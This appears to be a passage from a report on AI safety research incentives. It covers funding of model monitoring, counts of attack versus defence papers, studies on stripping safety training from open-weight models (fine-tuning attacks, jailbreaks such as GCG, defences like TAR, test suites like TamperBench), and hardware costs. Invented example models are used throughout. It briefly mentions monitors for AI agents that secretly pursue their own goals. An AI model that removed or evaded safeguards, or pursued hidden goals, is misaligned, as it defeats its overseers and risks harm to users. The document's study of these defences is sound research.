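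NSF funds related research elsewhere. OpenGrants, a site that reproduces award details, lists $410,000 for James Davis at Purdue University, for a project that runs until September 2030. Part of the work is a "lineage graph" that traces how models evolve and detects illicit modifications. A monitor would need this to connect Willow with Larch. FindGrants lists another award for a system that profiles open-source models handling text, images and sensor readings. It will rate them on qualities such as robustness and security, and recommend the best ones for tasks such as detecting pathogens in food. Both systems will need updates as new models appear.

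These sums are small compared with what NSF pays to create open models. NSF committed $75 million to an Allen Institute for AI project to build a suite of fully open models for scientists, and Nvidia added $77 million. NSF's share is about 36 times the VERITAS and Indiana awards combined. Training large models is expensive and checking them need not cost nearly as much, so the ratio doesn't show how much checking would be enough.

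### The case for funding methods

Funders have good reasons to prefer new methods. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* argues that many current tests are brittle, overlap heavily with one another, or are easy for developers to train a model to pass. Running such tests every week on every derivative of Larch would produce a long series of unreliable scores. On this view, money should go first to finding out which tests predict a model's behavior in real use.

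A method can also serve many users. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reports that the AI Safety Fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which helps show whether a model could help someone do dangerous work on viruses. Developers can run a benchmark like this on each new model without paying to design it again.

A grant to build a testing tool could save firms more than a grant to run the tests. In a hypothetical case, twenty firms each spend $50,000 a year on testing, and a $200,000 grant produces a tool that halves that cost. Together the firms save $500,000 a year. The same grant spent on running the tests would cover four firms for one year.

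But the tool saves money only for firms that test. If only two of the 20 did, it would save $50,000 a year and take four years to recover its cost. Low use is a realistic worry for open-weight models, since only one of the ten model families that Casper and colleagues examined reported a tampering evaluation. A better evaluation might have few users unless someone also paid to run it. Schmidt Sciences warns that the infrastructure for assessing and overseeing AI is not keeping pace with deployment, which is as much a reason to fund running tests as developing them.

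Open Philanthropy also offered general support to existing non-academic research organizations, along with money to start new ones. An organization with general support can keep a test suite up to date or answer users' questions without describing the work as a research project. Lists of research topics would not show this spending, so they may make upkeep look rarer than it is. The organization must still choose each year between maintaining old tests and starting new research, and it may want new results to show its next funder.

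At least one common grant condition should favour monitoring. According to Research Connect, applicants to the AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund had to propose research that would not otherwise happen. A public monitor that no customer will pay for meets this condition easily, perhaps more easily than an attack paper that a doctoral student might write anyway. The applicant would still have to persuade the institute that monitoring counts as research.

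### From calls to awards

Calls for proposals are an imperfect guide to what funders support. Thinking Machines calls its list of topics "non-exhaustive on purpose", and Open Philanthropy expected to fund some work outside its 21 areas. None of the Foresight Institute's three focus areas mentions incident records, yet one of its past grants paid for a curated database of AI security incidents. The institute describes only building the database, which needs regular additions to remain useful.

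Published lists of awards also leave gaps. FAR.AI, a safety research organization, distributes a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy to researchers whom experts nominate. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* names four projects, including an automated red-teaming system and methods to protect safety training against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, but these are not enough to show how FAR.AI will spend the whole sum. The AI Safety Fund names all 11 of its recent grantees but gives no individual budgets or durations. One of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly pursue goals of their own. The project's title does not show whether the monitors will become a lasting service or the work will end with a paper.

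The lists may also make the field look larger than it is. FAR.AI and Apollo Research both received money from the AI Safety Fund, and both tested Inkling for Thinking Machines before its release. If the same few organizations win grants from several programmes, adding up the lists will overstate how many people are available to check models.

Rejected proposals would be more informative than calls or awards. The AI Safety Fund chose its 11 projects from over 100 proposals. If 20 of the unsuccessful applicants had offered to monitor derivatives, the fund's preferences would help explain why so little monitoring gets done. If none had, researchers may not have wanted the work, or they may have decided from the call that such a proposal had no chance.

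## Counting papers: do conferences reward attacks over defences?

Academic careers in computer science depend heavily on conference papers. If conferences preferred attacks to defences, researchers would have a reason to write attack papers even when funders didn't share that preference. In a count published in May 2026, attack papers outnumber defence papers overall, mostly because of conferences on computer security and computer vision. At the leading general machine-learning conferences, defence papers slightly outnumber attack papers.

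### How Zhang counted

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) counts the attack and defence papers cited in 16 systematization papers. A systematization paper reviews and organizes the research on one security topic and points out gaps. The topics include speech recognition, model theft and filters against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

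Zhang sorted the cited papers by hand according to their main contribution. To do this, Zhang used each paper's title and its description in the systematization paper, then checked the abstract if the label was still unclear. After removing duplicates, Zhang had 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper.

Some labels are debatable. Zhang classes tools that block facial recognition as attacks because they defeat a recognition system, but someone avoiding surveillance would call them a defence. Zhang put surveys, benchmarks and datasets into a third category and left it out of the analysis. A published audit of the invented medical model Larch-Clinic would probably belong in that category too, so the count doesn't measure how often researchers publish audits.

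Zhang also looked at a group of ordinary surveys. For the 15 where Zhang calculated a ratio, the ratios averaged 2.15 attacks per defence and ranged from 0.31 to 5.13.

Averaging ratios exaggerates the imbalance, however. Suppose one survey cites four attacks and one defence, and another cites one attack and four defences. Together they cite five of each, but their ratios (4 and 0.25) average 2.13. The 15 surveys together cite 627 attacks and 374 defences, a ratio of 1.68 to 1. Zhang's table also lists a survey on machine unlearning (making a model forget some of its training data) with 14 attacks and 68 defences but no ratio. Including it lowers the overall ratio to 1.45 to 1. Both totals may count some papers more than once, and the table lists 24 surveys although the text mentions 21.

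### How much a few surveys matter

The main figure of 1.24 is also less stable than it looks, because two of the 16 systematization papers are extreme. One covers black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only a model's outputs, and cites 172 attacks and five defences. The other covers certified robustness, meaning mathematical guarantees that small changes to an input will not change a model's answer, and cites 19 attacks and 162 defences. The table shows how the total changes without them.

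| Citations included | Attacks | Defences | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 papers, without duplicates | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| All 16 papers, with duplicates | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| With duplicates, minus black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| With duplicates, minus certified robustness | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| With duplicates, minus both | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |

Attacks outnumber defences in every row, but the ratio varies from near balance to almost two to one, so the finding that attacks lead is more reliable than the size of the lead. In Zhang's table, 12 of the 16 papers cite more attacks than defences (11 according to the text), and the median paper cites about 1.8 attacks per defence.

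Removing duplicates reduced the attack total by 18% and the defence total by only 8%, so the systematization papers cite the same attacks more often than they cite the same defences. This may mean that successful attack papers earn wider recognition, or just that the topics overlap, since two of the 16 papers cover almost the same family of attacks on jointly trained models.

The choice of topics also affects the total. Zhang observes that the five most attack-heavy papers each cover a particular class of attack, while the defence-heavy ones mostly cover a particular method of protection. Sixteen papers on other topics could have produced a different ratio.

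None of the figures separates open-weight from closed models. The closest evidence comes from four surveys on large language models, the kind of AI model that powers chatbots. Together, the surveys cite 156 attacks and 86 defences (1.81 to 1). But the systematization paper on jailbreak filters cites more defences (58) than attacks (35).

### Security conferences and machine-learning conferences

Zhang also grouped the 16 papers' citations by where the cited work appeared. Security venues had published 189 of the attacks and 90 of the defences, or 2.10 to 1. AI venues were closer to balance, with 332 attacks and 297 defences, or 1.12 to 1. Individual conferences differ even more.

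| Field | Conference | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|
| Security | USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| Security | IEEE S&P | 3.00 |
| Security | NDSS | 2.33 |
| Security | ACM CCS | 1.95 |
| General AI and machine learning | ICLR | 0.95 |
| General AI and machine learning | ICML | 0.84 |
| General AI and machine learning | NeurIPS | 0.82 |
| General AI and machine learning | AAAI | 0.71 |
| Computer vision | CVPR | 4.64 |
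| Computer vision | ICCV | 10.00 |
| Computer vision | ECCV | 17.00 |

These figures count against the claim that machine-learning conferences in general favour attacks. AI venues have a small surplus of attacks only because Zhang's category includes the vision conferences. Zhang suggests that vision leans towards attacks because its researchers have long studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them, and because defences in the field struggled to gain credibility. The evidence for a preference is stronger in security, where all four major conferences lean towards attacks.

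The two extreme systematization papers may also have affected this split. One covers certified robustness, a mathematical subject that suits machine-learning conferences. If most of its 162 defences appeared at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, they could account for the whole surplus of defences there. The other paper's 172 black-box attacks could likewise explain much of the imbalance in vision. Zhang has published the dataset, so anyone can recalculate the ratios without these two papers.

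### Citations, acceptance and reward

Survey writers pick papers that fit their argument and tend to omit those that are obscure, weak or very recent, so the papers they cite are not a random sample of published work. Zhang acknowledges that the figures may reflect how these surveys represent the field, and recommends repeating the analysis on a large independent collection of papers.

Even with a complete list of published papers, we could not tell whether attacks or defences are easier to publish. Suppose a conference receives 200 attack papers and accepts 50, and receives 100 defence papers and accepts 40. It publishes 1.25 attacks for each defence, almost exactly Zhang's overall ratio. Yet a defence has a 40% chance of acceptance and an attack only 25%, so a researcher who cared only about getting published should write a defence. Similarly, NeurIPS might accept a higher share of attacks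 but still publish more defences because it receives many more of them.

Besides publication, researchers may get press coverage or a job offer for attacking a famous model or for creating a defence that a large developer adopts, but Zhang's count cannot measure these rewards.

### Why attacks may be easier to publish

Zhang argues that attack papers face a lower bar for novelty. A researcher can find a new weakness, apply a known attack to a new target, or break a system under untried conditions. Each new model is another target. After the release of the GPT models, for example, researchers wrote many papers on membership inference, or working out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. One of the systematization papers criticizes many of these papers for weak evaluation.

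Attacks and defences also face different standards of proof. An attack succeeds if it breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, while a defence has to work across many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the model much slower or less useful. Protecting a model against one threat can also make it more vulnerable to another. If someone later breaks a defence, the original claim looks wrong, but the discovery of a weakness keeps its prestige after the attack stops working.

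Cost and secrecy could add to the imbalance. Researchers can extract a neural network by using fairly accessible laboratory equipment to measure physical signals from the chip that runs it. Preventing this may require redesigning the hardware. Companies that build such protections have little reason to publish them, so the academic literature may contain fewer defences than engineers use.

These explanations are plausible, but Zhang supports them with examples and does not measure how reviewers treat attack and defence papers. Cost and secrecy would lead to a surplus of attack papers even if reviewers treated both kinds equally. The arguments about novelty and proof should also apply at NeurIPS and ICML, where Zhang finds no surplus. Either reviewers there judge papers differently from security reviewers, or the choice of surveys created the contrast.

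A stricter standard for defences may also be justified, because exaggerated claims about a defence can persuade a developer to release an unsafe model, whereas exaggerated claims about an attack waste other researchers' time and may cause unnecessary alarm. Casper and colleagues report a gap between the claims in defence papers and the results of outside tests, which gives reviewers good reason to ask for more evidence.

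### Mapping threats and deploying defences

Zhang considers two objections to the idea that the field should reward defence research more. The first is that researchers have to understand how systems fail before they can protect them, so a surplus of attacks may be what the field needs at this stage, and premature defences could be weak or misleading. The second is that attack research can correct exaggerated fears. For example, one systematization paper showed that some threats to jointly trained models were less serious than earlier work had suggested.

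Zhang replies that researchers have already spent years cataloguing some kinds of attack, including adversarial examples and membership inference, and that another attack paper in those areas may be worth less than a better defence. If the imbalance existed only because the field was young, it should have shrunk as the field matured. In Zhang's data, attacks pulled ahead around 2016 and the gap was widest in 2021. It narrowed after 2022, but Zhang attributes this to surveys lagging behind new papers.

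The reply is less convincing for open-weight chat models. Most of the models now in use appeared after 2022, the period that Zhang's data cover worst. Users also create new kinds of derivatives, such as the merged model Willow, and perhaps nobody has studied the weaknesses of these. Zhang accepts a moderate version of the objection, that some areas still need mostly attack research.

The other objection is that too few defences are deployed. Many already exist on paper, but they slow models down, cost money or require changes to hardware and working practices. More papers would not remove those obstacles. Larch thinks a developer that adopted one existing method of resisting tampering might do more good than ten new papers. Casper and colleagues reviewed ten model families and found no mention of training to resist tampering for any of them.

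Zhang grants that this may be right in some areas and broadens the proposal to include deployment engineering and maintaining benchmarks. But Zhang insists that public research remains necessary because other people cannot learn from defences that companies keep private. The broader proposal matters for open-weight models because maintenance would include much of the routine checking that neither attack nor defence papers provide. Zhang does not say how to reward this work.

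### Small improvements to jailbreaks

A count gives every attack paper the same weight, though some add much less than others. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, an ICLR 2025 essay, Rando complained that jailbreak research had become like ImageNet, a benchmark on which researchers competed for small gains in image recognition. In the typical paper he describes, a variation on a known method raises the success rate by 5% on models already known to be vulnerable. Many authors just invent another fictional scenario in which a model will comply with a harmful request.

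Rando argues that these refinements matter little, pointing out that researchers still test a model's robustness with the original version of GCG. This early method automatically searches for text that makes a model comply when added to a request. Later versions perform slightly better but have not replaced it. He wants conference papers to reveal new types of weakness, break defences that people claim are robust, or examine new systems such as AI agents. His description fits Mandler's model, in which career-minded scientists choose slight variations on existing work, though the essay doesn't measure how many papers are incremental.

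Rando also records colleagues' replies. Some thought that researchers are poor judges of their own work's impact and that reviewers should share the responsibility. Others defended incremental papers because they bring newcomers into the field and build knowledge that could eventually lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees with the second group, but would prefer people to work on more promising problems whenever possible.

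Another reply was that models are becoming harder to jailbreak in practice. Rando accepts this but believes most of the improvement comes from closed systems with many components around the model. Someone who downloads Larch gets only the model and would have to add the other components.

Rando's standard makes sense for a conference, but it would be less useful to people who need to know whether a particular model is safe today. He sees very little contribution in showing that a small change to an attack defeats a patched safeguard, whereas a hospital would want to know if this was true of its copy of Larch-Clinic. Incremental jailbreak papers sometimes provide such information by accident, when researchers try an old method on new models. If conferences stopped accepting these papers, someone else would have to pay for those checks.

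### What conferences tell reviewers

Current reviewer instructions do not favour attacks. They ask for originality, but most define it broadly. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers that originality need not mean a new method and that new insights from evaluating existing methods are equally valuable. ICML (2026) uses similar wording and has reviewers score originality from 1 to 4, alongside soundness, presentation and significance. It lists "well-known results" among the possible grounds for a strong rejection. ICLR (2026) does not require state-of-the-art performance, but expects a paper to demonstrate "new, relevant, impactful knowledge".

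NeurIPS now has a category for negative results, but to qualify, a result must matter to the field and contradict a popular belief. Suppose a hobbyist compressed Larch to run on a laptop, and a student showed that it still refused everything it had refused before. This finding would reassure the hobbyist's users, but it would not qualify if most researchers already expected it.

Audits have a clearer route through a separate track on evaluations and datasets, where NeurIPS (2026) recognizes replications, audits and stress tests as a type of contribution and values negative results with rigorous support. But the category is for work that examines evaluations, and reviewers look for new insights into their limits. It would suit a study showing that a popular safety test misses dangerous errors in medical derivatives, but not a report that only gave Larch-Clinic's score on the test.

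USENIX, the security conference with the most attack-heavy record in Zhang's data, also has neutral rules. It invites work on both attacks and defences in machine learning. It also offers a prize, funded by Meta, for working prototypes that make the internet safer, particularly through prevention and defence, according to USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026). Its written rules therefore do not explain why Zhang found 3.5 attacks for each defence there. The conference will not accept replication papers in 2027, although USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) invited them for the previous meeting.

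### Acceptance rates by type of paper

Reviewers may not follow their instructions, so acceptance rates for attacks and defences would be a better test of what conferences reward. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Statistics* (2026) reports that ICLR accepted 5,340 of 19,814 submissions, or 27%, but does not give rates by type of paper. Because ICLR publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers, a researcher could label a sample of security submissions as attacks, defences, audits or replications and compare their acceptance rates.

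The comparison would have to include withdrawn papers. Authors withdrew 5,134 submissions from ICLR 2026, with an average score of 3.36, compared with 3.96 for rejected papers. If defence papers were more likely than attack papers to be withdrawn after poor reviews, leaving out withdrawals would overstate the acceptance rate of defence papers relative to attack papers.

A difference in acceptance rates could also reflect the quality of the papers. A researcher could check this by comparing attack and defence papers with the same score for soundness, which ICML asks reviewers to judge separately from originality. But ICML releases reviews of rejected papers only if their authors agree, and those authors may not be typical.

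## A series of studies: what repeated papers on safeguard removal added

Following one topic over several years can show what each new paper adds, which a count like Zhang's cannot. Safeguard removal suits this because researchers have published on it steadily since 2023, often with similar results. Some papers proved that users could undo a model's safety training. Others presented a cheaper or different way to do it, showed that a published defence was weaker than its inventors had claimed, or introduced test suites for others to use.

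### The first proofs

In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a little fine-tuning could undo the safety training of Meta's Llama models and of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers adapt. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data could weaken a model's refusals, though to a lesser extent. This matters to firms like the maker of Larch-Clinic, which never meant to remove any safeguards.

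At least two other teams published similar demonstrations that month. Yang and colleagues called theirs "shadow alignment", and Lermen and colleagues showed that the problem extended to a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters. These papers quickly settled the basic point for models of quite different sizes.

Many more papers followed. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) cite 17 papers that used small amounts of fine-tuning to restore suppressed behaviour or knowledge. Five of these date from 2023. This list of related work is not exhaustive and does not sort the papers by target model. A complete count by year and model would show how often researchers simply moved on to the newest release.

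### Cheaper and different routes

Some later papers lowered the cost of removing safeguards or targeted different models. Zhan and colleagues removed protections from GPT-4 through fine-tuning. Arditi and colleagues traced refusals to a single direction in a model's internal activity. This helps explain why refusals are so easy to remove, so defenders learn more from it than they would from another successful attack.

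Making an attack cheaper matters most while the cost still keeps people out. If the price of stripping Larch's refusals fell from $100,000 to $200, many more people could afford it, but a further fall to $100 would make little difference. (These prices are invented.) Copying also makes cost less important, because once Larch-Free is on a host, the next attacker pays nothing. Tse and colleagues point out that one person's modified version can reach many users.

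A new way to remove safeguards is more informative when it gets around a defence. Most defences for open-weight models assume that an attacker will fine-tune the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested models with such defences against well-known methods that involve no fine-tuning. Attack success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96% across three benchmarks. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper covering three small models, similarly argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete measure, because people who run a model themselves can often get around its safeguards with fewer resources.

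Kuo and colleagues claimed that nobody had systematically tried these attacks on the defended models, not that the attacks were new. Their work was close to a routine audit, but readers could not have learned its result from the original defence papers.

### Defences that looked stronger than they were

The history of one defence, TAR, shows what repeated testing can add. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They designed it to remove knowledge useful for making weapons, so that later fine-tuning could not restore it. They tested it with multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, where guessing scores 25% and the undefended model scored 70.5%. After a range of attacks, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while the four other methods they compared all ended above 60%.

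In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-tested TAR and another defence, RepNoise. They repeated three of the original attacks on TAR five times each and allowed randomness between runs, which the original code had not done. The published scores fell within the range they obtained, so the first team had reported its results accurately. But the best of the five runs scored above 60% for all three attacks, and the best run is what matters for security because an attacker can keep trying.

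TAR also looked stronger because its inventors averaged their results over 28 test attacks, most of them variations on the same approach. They had found one type of attack that largely broke the defence, but it accounted for only two of the 28 and barely affected the average.

Qi and colleagues also found that training the models on unrelated or harmless material brought back much of the harmful information that both defences were supposed to remove. The defences had probably hidden the information rather than erased it, which an attack on an undefended model could not have revealed.

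Two later studies added evidence about how much TAR damages a model's general abilities. Che and colleagues tested it alongside seven other methods of erasing hazardous knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TAR was the only one to withstand most of their fine-tuning attacks, which were much shorter than those of Qi and colleagues. But the model treated with TAR scored 0.12 on a test of conversation, compared with 0.78 for the original model. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined another version of TAR, built to refuse harmful requests. It reduced the worst harmfulness score after an attack by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from about 0.45 to 0.18, even before any attack. A developer who read only the first paper on TAR could have overestimated the protection and underestimated the damage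 to the model.

These corrections were relevant to policy. Qi and colleagues cite 2024 guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, to show that policymakers had begun to suggest durable safeguards as a way to manage open-weight models. They recommend that researchers state the limits of a defence as precisely as manufacturers rate a safe. A TL-15 rating, for example, means a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes.

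### Tampering evaluations and shared suites

Che and colleagues used safeguard removal to measure risk. An evaluator who only sends prompts to a model finds some of its failures but cannot be sure of finding the worst, so they tested whether modifying the model would give a more cautious estimate. They compared fine-tuning attacks with five kinds of prompt-based attack on 65 models derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On 64 of them, fine-tuning recovered at least as much hazardous knowledge as the best prompt-based attack.

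Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute then ran an attack that they had kept secret from the other researchers. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. This suggests that a tampering evaluation can reveal vulnerability to unpublished attacks, including attacks on closed models. However, all 65 models came from the same original model. A smaller experiment on refusals used nine models, too few to show whether success at tampering reliably predicted success with prompts.

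Shared test suites make such tests easier to repeat and compare. Hossain and colleagues found that papers on defences lacked a standard evaluation, so readers could not reliably tell which defence worked best. Their suite, TamperBench, runs a standard set of attacks and measures both harmfulness and general ability. A single script can test any model on Hugging Face, so checking Larch-Clinic would take computing time but little new programming.

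They tested 21 open-weight models, including five with defences, against nine kinds of tampering. Every model had at least one serious failure. When the loss of general ability was limited to 10%, the worst harmfulness scores all exceeded 0.74. They also applied seven defences to each of three models, and no defence withstood full-strength attacks while keeping the model useful.

The suite also helped to improve defences. When Hossain and colleagues used it to tune a defence called Booster against a deliberately weakened attack, the harmfulness score of one Qwen3 model after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. The improvement disappeared against a strong attack, but the tuned defence could still be useful to a developer mainly worried about careless users.

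TamperBench is one of several suites. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) had already provided tools for testing models with and without their safeguards. *TamperTest*, presented at ICLR in 2026, tracks a model throughout fine-tuning to show how its safeguards weaken. Researchers can cross-check results between suites, but the work of maintaining them is divided. Researchers can also get a publication more easily by creating a suite than by adding a model to someone else's.

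### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI used safeguard removal to help decide whether to release gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took it as established that users could strip refusals from any open-weight model. They did this to gpt-oss, cutting its refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without reducing its general abilities. They then asked how dangerous a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least $1 million could make the model.

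OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The biology version did slightly better than existing open-weight models on some tests, but worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk threshold. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and 3–5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web access. Extra training barely improved gpt-oss at hacking, and most of its failures on hacking tasks came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management.

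OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the model. This is the clearest case in the series of a study affecting what a developer did. But the company was assessing its own product, and it acknowledges that more varied training data and better tools might have produced a more capable attacker. It also did not give rival open-weight models the same training, but this made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it does not weaken the conclusion that the release added little risk.

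Wallace and colleagues recognize a drawback of comparing each new model with those already available. If every release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, a long series of them could greatly increase risk without any single release appearing to cause the increase.

### The move towards filtering training data

If a developer can't erase hazardous knowledge from a model, an alternative is never to teach it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered hazardous biology out of a model's training data. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. It also removed many harmless documents.

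OpenAI's result was less encouraging. The company roughly halved the biology-related material in several of gpt-oss's training datasets, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose training data had no such reduction. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because removing some of the material on a topic is a weaker measure than filtering out all of it. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can limit technical knowledge, but that its success depends on how developers do it. Filtering seems less effective against simple tendencies, such as toxic language.

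Even successful filtering makes an attack more expensive but not impossible. An undated Effective Altruism Forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* probably cost about $200. The models were small, and it is unclear how the cost would grow for larger ones.

### What developers and policymakers took up

The table lists seven studies from the series and any visible sign that they influenced developers or policy.

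| Study | Date | Models | Claim to novelty | Sign of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* | October 2023 | Llama models, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Users can undo safety training, even by accident | A developer's risk framework repeats the finding about accidents |
| Qi and colleagues | December 2024 (preprint) | Llama models with two published defences | Small changes to tests overturn claims of durability | Later researchers cite it as a reason for standard tests |
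| Che and colleagues | February 2025 | 65 versions of Llama 3, plus nine for refusals | Tampering can help estimate other risks | Thinking Machines cites it in its grant call |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | July 2025 | Open-weight models | A toolkit to measure what safeguards conceal | TamperBench includes its safety test |
| Wallace and colleagues | August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Maximum danger after hostile training | Contributed to OpenAI's release decision |
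| Hossain and colleagues | February 2026 | 21 models, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral | First unified framework for tamper resistance | Thinking Machines cites it in its grant call |
| Kuo and colleagues | May 2026 | Open-weight models with defences | Simple attacks that earlier tests left out | Too recent to judge |

The first demonstrations of safeguard removal did not quickly change developers' practice. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety testing for Llama 3, released in 2024, did not include tampering. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues still found no sign in public documents that leading open-weight developers rigorously tested their models with the safeguards removed.

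Some developers now accept that open-weight models can lose their safeguards. Tse and colleagues, who include staff of the developer Z.AI, list deliberate tampering and accidental loss of safeguards among the risks of open release. They recommend more cautious risk thresholds for open-weight models. Thinking Machines calls the gpt-oss study a useful starting point for its own questions about worst-case risk. These citations show that developers have read the research, though they may have reached the same view without it.

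After the first papers showed that safeguards could be removed, the most influential studies tested a claim or informed a decision. Papers that only made removal cheaper had less visible influence, although developers may have used them privately to judge how much skill an attacker needs.

Several kinds of funder supported the influential work. OpenAI grants and Princeton fellowships funded some of the researchers who re-tested TAR. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, supplied computing power for both TamperBench and the study by Che and colleagues. Coefficient Giving and Canadian and German public funders also supported TamperBench's researchers. OpenAI's own staff did the gpt-oss study. The re-tests also earned academic credit through papers at ICLR and other peer-reviewed venues, so the rewards for novelty did not prevent this kind of checking and may have encouraged it.

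### When one more attack adds knowledge

Suppose a student strips the refusals from Larch and submits a paper about it. One view is that the paper would repeat a settled point, as Rando complains jailbreak papers do. TamperBench is good evidence for this view. Among undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters, the worst harmfulness scores after tampering ranged only from 0.86 to 0.90, so anyone who had tested one could have predicted the others to within 0.04. Larch has eight billion parameters, so its score would probably be similar. Developers would learn little from the paper, and it might help attackers.

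The opposing view is that every new model or defence needs its own test, and that many repeat attacks are routine audits published as novelties. TamperBench also supports this view. Qwen3 models with safety and instruction training were generally somewhat harder to tamper with than their base versions, while the reverse was true for Llama 3. The differences were mostly modest, but applying one family's results to the other would have been misleading.

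Whether the student's paper is worth writing depends on what she wants to find out. If she only wants to know whether someone can remove the refusals of an ordinary new model, they almost certainly can. If Larch comes with a new defence, the outcome is much less predictable, because published claims about defences have failed when retested. If she wants to know what Larch could do without its refusals, she cannot learn this from older papers, because the answer depends on Larch's own abilities. OpenAI had to run a new test to answer this for gpt-oss, even though it already knew the refusals could be removed.

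One way to separate these cases is to ask informed people to predict the result in advance. If they confidently agree and are right, the test has served as an audit, which may still be valuable to whoever uses the model, but researchers learn little from it. If they disagree, or are confidently wrong, the result is worth publishing.

Conference papers are also a poor way to deliver audits. Hossain and colleagues posted TamperBench in February 2026 for a conference that August. The newest models they tested included Qwen3. By the time of the conference, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* was already testing a Qwen3.5 model. To get an audit published, a researcher may also have to change the method enough to call it new, which makes the result harder to compare with earlier ones.

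The hospital considering Larch-Clinic already has reason to believe that a determined attacker could strip the model's safeguards. It still needs to know how much the vendor accidentally weakened them while training on clinical letters, which none of these papers shows. An existing test suite could measure this in a routine audit.

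## Cost and survey evidence: why academic work concentrates on small models

Larch-Clinic, the invented medical model, has eight billion parameters and would fit on a single desktop graphics card, so auditing it would take little hardware. The largest open-weight models need dozens of data-centre chips, and a typical university researcher can use about four. Cost therefore helps explain why academics seldom study the largest models, but it does little to explain any shortage of audits of small ones.

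### How much memory a model needs

Running a model requires holding its weights in the memory of one or more accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that do the calculations. Each weight, or parameter, usually takes two bytes, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 GB. In October 2026 Mistral AI said its Large 4 model has 1.05 trillion parameters, which comes to 2.1 TB. A common data-centre accelerator has 80 GB of memory, so a model of that size needs at least 27 of them.

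Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, needs about eight times as much memory. For each weight, the computer typically stores the weight itself (two bytes), the latest correction to it (two bytes), a more precise copy of the weight (four bytes) and two running averages of past corrections (eight bytes). At 16 bytes per weight, the smaller model needs about 112 GB and the larger one 16.8 TB.

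Quantizing a model from 16 bits per weight to four cuts the memory its weights need to a quarter, though the compressed copy may behave a little differently from the original. Partial fine-tuning methods, the best known of which is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), train a small number of added weights and leave the original ones unchanged. If the added weights amount to 1% of the model, only they need 16 bytes per parameter.

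Some models use only part of their weights for each word or piece of a word. Mixtral, for example, has 47 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion at a time, according to *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026), a study of how jailbreaks vary with model size and location. This makes the model faster but saves little memory. Mixtral still needs 94 GB because the next word may need different weights.

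| Task | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion | 1.05 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run at two bytes per weight | 14 GB (1) | 140 GB (2) | 2.1 TB (27) |
| Run at four bits per weight | 3.5 GB (1) | 35 GB (1) | 525 GB (7) |
| Partial fine-tuning, 1% added weights | 15 GB (1) | 151 GB (2) | 2.3 TB (29) |
| The same, with the original weights at four bits | 4.6 GB (1) | 46 GB (1) | 693 GB (9) |
| Full fine-tuning | 112 GB (2) | 1.12 TB (14) | 16.8 TB (210) |

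The numbers in brackets are the fewest 80 GB accelerators that could hold the model. Real experiments need more, because the computer also has to store the text it is processing and its intermediate results. It can move some of this data to ordinary memory, but then it runs more slowly.

FAR.AI's researchers ran short of memory in their work on *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. The largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, needs 810 GB, and their eight accelerators had 640 GB in total. They had to compress the model and write separate code to fine-tune it, and they could not apply their second method of removing safeguards.

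### What academics can use

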